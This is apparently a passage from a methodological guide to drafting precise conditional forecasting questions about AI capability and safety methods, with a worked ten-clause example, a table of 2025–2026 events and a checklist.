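In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this work language models can do. They started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and had agents with web access propose 14,073 rough questions. Another agent gave each one full resolution criteria. Separate agents then rated each question's quality, its ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve it. The researchers kept only questions with the top rating on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499, about one in nine of the rough questions.

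Three Gemini 3 Pro agents resolved the questions in January 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 acted as tiebreaker on the 131 where they disagreed. An expert forecaster checked a random 100 by hand and found that three should have been void. The system had caught one of those. It had also given two wrong Yes or No answers, which makes four errors in total. With a uniform prior, the estimated rates are

annulment: (3 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 3.9%

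resolution error: (4 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 4.9%

Bosse and colleagues compare the 3.9% with a historical annulment rate of about 8% on Metaculus. The 95% interval for the 3.9% is 1.1% to 8.4%, so the system may be no better than Metaculus. Outside forecasters also rejected 8.1% of a sample of 149 questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. All the questions had to resolve by the end of 2025, about three months after the agents wrote them, whereas a capability condition may stay open for years.

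The three void cases all involved unavailable data. A US government shutdown had halted one data collection, and in the other two the permitted sources never published the required figure. Fallback rules are meant for these failures, which the automated resolvers handled badly. Without Opus 4.5, the Gemini agents would have voided nothing, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the source was admissible. The agents also had trouble establishing that an obscure event had not happened, which is what a No on a capability condition requires. It therefore helps to use sources that list every qualifying model on one page.

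Bosse and colleagues leave conditional questions to future work. For now, their results support using agents to look for gaps in a draft question more strongly than using them to resolve it.

### The running example in full

The running example might begin as a thought like this:

> Once open models are as capable as GPT-6 Astra, will model spec midtraining still make them behave?

A first attempt at precision gives:

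> If an open-weight model scores at least 70% on ARC-AGI-3 before 1 January 2029, will model spec midtraining cut its harmful behaviour in the email-agent test by at least half?

This has a number, a date and a named test, and many drafters would stop here. But it doesn't specify the harness, who runs ARC-AGI-3, which date counts or what happens if ARC Prize drops the benchmark. It also leaves open who retrains the model, by when, and what to do if the model rarely misbehaves in the first place. The final version deals with these points:

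> **If an open-weight model about as capable as GPT-6 Astra appears in 2027, will model spec midtraining at least halve its harmful behaviour in the email-agent test?**
>
> 1. **Model.** A general-purpose language model qualifies if it meets clause 2 and its developer releases it in 2027 (UTC). The public must be able to download the finished weights and a version saved before fine-tuning. One set of weights must produce every score, and a model with changed weights is a new model. If several models qualify, the first one that the resolver confirms counts.
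> 2. **Level.** The model must meet at least two of these thresholds: (a) on Epoch AI's public general index, its lead over GPT-5 is at least 0.9 times GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet; (b) it scores at least 70.0% on the ARC-AGI-3 Semi-Private set, in a run by ARC Prize on the Standard harness at any reasoning setting; (c) its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP, including the base model and all reinforcement learning but not teacher models or the writing of synthetic data.
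> 3. **Sources.** The resolver uses Epoch AI's own pages for (a) and ARC Prize's own pages for (b). For (c), the resolver uses the developer's public figure if it follows the counting rule in (c). Otherwise, the resolver uses an Epoch AI estimate with a "Confident" rating that is not based on benchmark scores, plus Epoch AI's fine-tuning figure if there is one. News reports do not count.
> 4. **Reading.** For each measure, the resolver uses the first results that the source shows 90 days or more after the model's release and ignores later corrections. For (a), Epoch AI must also have published that edition of the index at least 90 days after the release. The resolver uses central estimates, not intervals, and does not round. A lower bound counts as an estimate of that value, and a range with no central estimate counts at its lower end.
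> 5. **Lost sources.** If a source closes or its maintainer withdraws the test, results that already count under clause 4 stand. For (a) or (b), a successor replaces the old measure if the maintainer names it as the replacement and has published a result on it for GPT-6 Astra (between 10% and 80%, if it is a percentage). A model must then beat that result. If a measure has no working source and no successor, a model must meet both of the other thresholds.
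> 6. **Silence.** If at least two measures still have a working source on 31 March 2028 and no model has qualified by 30 June 2028, the condition resolves No. If fewer than two measures do and no model has qualified, a panel of three, named before the question opens, decides by 30 June 2028 whether an open-weight model from 2027 is at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra on general tasks, and which one. The panel decides by majority and publishes its reasons. Without a majority, the question is void.
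> 7. **Timing.** The crossing date is the model's release date, even if the results arrive later. A test of the method counts if its authors publish it after that date and within 12 months of the release or six months of the confirmation, whichever is later. Nothing published after 31 December 2028 counts.
> 8. **Test.** Anyone may run the test. They train two models from the version saved before fine-tuning, one with the archived midtraining recipe and specification and one without, and otherwise use the same procedure. Each model must reach at least 80% of the released model's own score on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. They then run the archived email-agent test 1,000 times on each model, at its highest reasoning setting and with no external filters.
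> 9. **Outcome.** Let r₀ be the rate of harmful behaviour without the method and r the rate with it. If r₀ is at least 5%, the question resolves Yes when (r₀ − r) / r₀ is at least 0.5 and No otherwise. If r₀ is below 5%, or nobody publishes a qualifying test in time, the question is void. The first qualifying test counts.
> 10. **Intent.** The drafter wants to know whether the method works on an open model about as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The resolver uses this aim to interpret unclear wording in the other clauses, but not to override clear wording.

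The condition covers only open-weight models because outsiders can retrain them, and because Costa found compute figures for every open-weight system in the audit. On the present scale, threshold (a) is a score of 168. Threshold (b) is a little above Astra's 62.7%. Threshold (c) is about a tenth of the estimate for Astra and is meant to exclude small models that do well only on tests. A model can still satisfy the condition by meeting only (a) and (b), which are both based on tests, but requiring (c) would let one missing estimate block the condition.

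The deadline for the model is now a year earlier, so that the test can finish before 2029. On Metaculus, clauses 1 to 6 would form the parent question, and clauses 7 to 9 would form the child question. Clause 10 must appear in the resolution criteria of both, because Metaculus normally doesn't use the background section to resolve a question.

Forecasters also need to know which futures to consider. *AI safety forecasting questions* discusses two options for a condition on the first model trained with some multiple of GPT-4's compute. Forecasters can picture the median future, with a typical amount of safety work and regulation, or average over all futures. The median is easier to think about, but each forecaster pictures a different one. A conditional probability is already an average over all futures that meet the condition, so the draft above needs no extra clause.

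The biggest weakness is that clause 8 is expensive to satisfy. If the condition has a 50% chance of being met, and there is then a 30% chance that somebody publishes a qualifying test, the question has only a 15% chance of being scored. A drafter who can't find a laboratory willing to run the test should lower X to a model that a university group can afford to retrain.

### Six events from 2025 and 2026

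Some of these events affected sources that the final version doesn't use. In those cases, the table applies the same kind of change to a source that the final version does use.

| Event | Equivalent in this question | Answer | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's revised suite moved Claude Opus 4.5 across a five-hour line | A later edition of Epoch AI's index moves a model from 167.8 to 168.2 | The model still misses threshold (a) | 4 |
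| OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified | ARC Prize withdraws ARC-AGI-3 and names no replacement | The question continues, and a model must meet (a) and (c) | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on two harnesses | An open-weight model gets the same two scores | The model misses threshold (b) | 2 |
| OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework | Li and colleagues publish a new version of the email-agent test | The archived version counts | 8 |
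| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | A developer announces strong results but never releases the weights | The model does not count, and a later one can | 1 |
| Metaculus annulled the question about a government finding on 10²⁶ FLOP | Epoch AI stops estimating compute and developers publish no figures | The question continues, and a model must meet (a) and (b) | 5 |

The first precise version gives a clear answer in only three of the six cases. Changes to Epoch AI's index or its compute estimates don't affect it because it uses neither, and the shelved model doesn't qualify because its weights aren't public. In the harness case, this version supports both a yes and a no.

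The final version passes partly because the drafter wrote its clauses with all six events in mind. It would be fairer to give the text to somebody else and ask them for a seventh event. For example, a developer might publish a model's weights under a licence that forbids retraining. The model would qualify under clause 1 because the public can download it, but probably nobody could lawfully run the test in clause 8, so the question would be void. A drafter who spots this in time can add "under a licence that permits retraining" to clause 1.

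### Checklist for judging a condition

Several of these checks come from the instructions that Bosse and colleagues gave their agents.

- Why might the method fail at level X, and does the measure track that cause?
- Would ten people who read the criteria and the source agree on the answer?
- Does each source exist today, and does it show a figure for the kind of model in question?
- Can the condition resolve No as well as Yes?
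- What happens if the source closes, changes version or publishes only a bound?
- Which date counts, in which time zone, and how much time is left to test the method after a late confirmation?
- If the condition combines measures, could one cause make them all wrong together?
- Who is able to test the method on the model that qualifies, and what happens if nobody does?
- How could a model meet the wording without having the capability?
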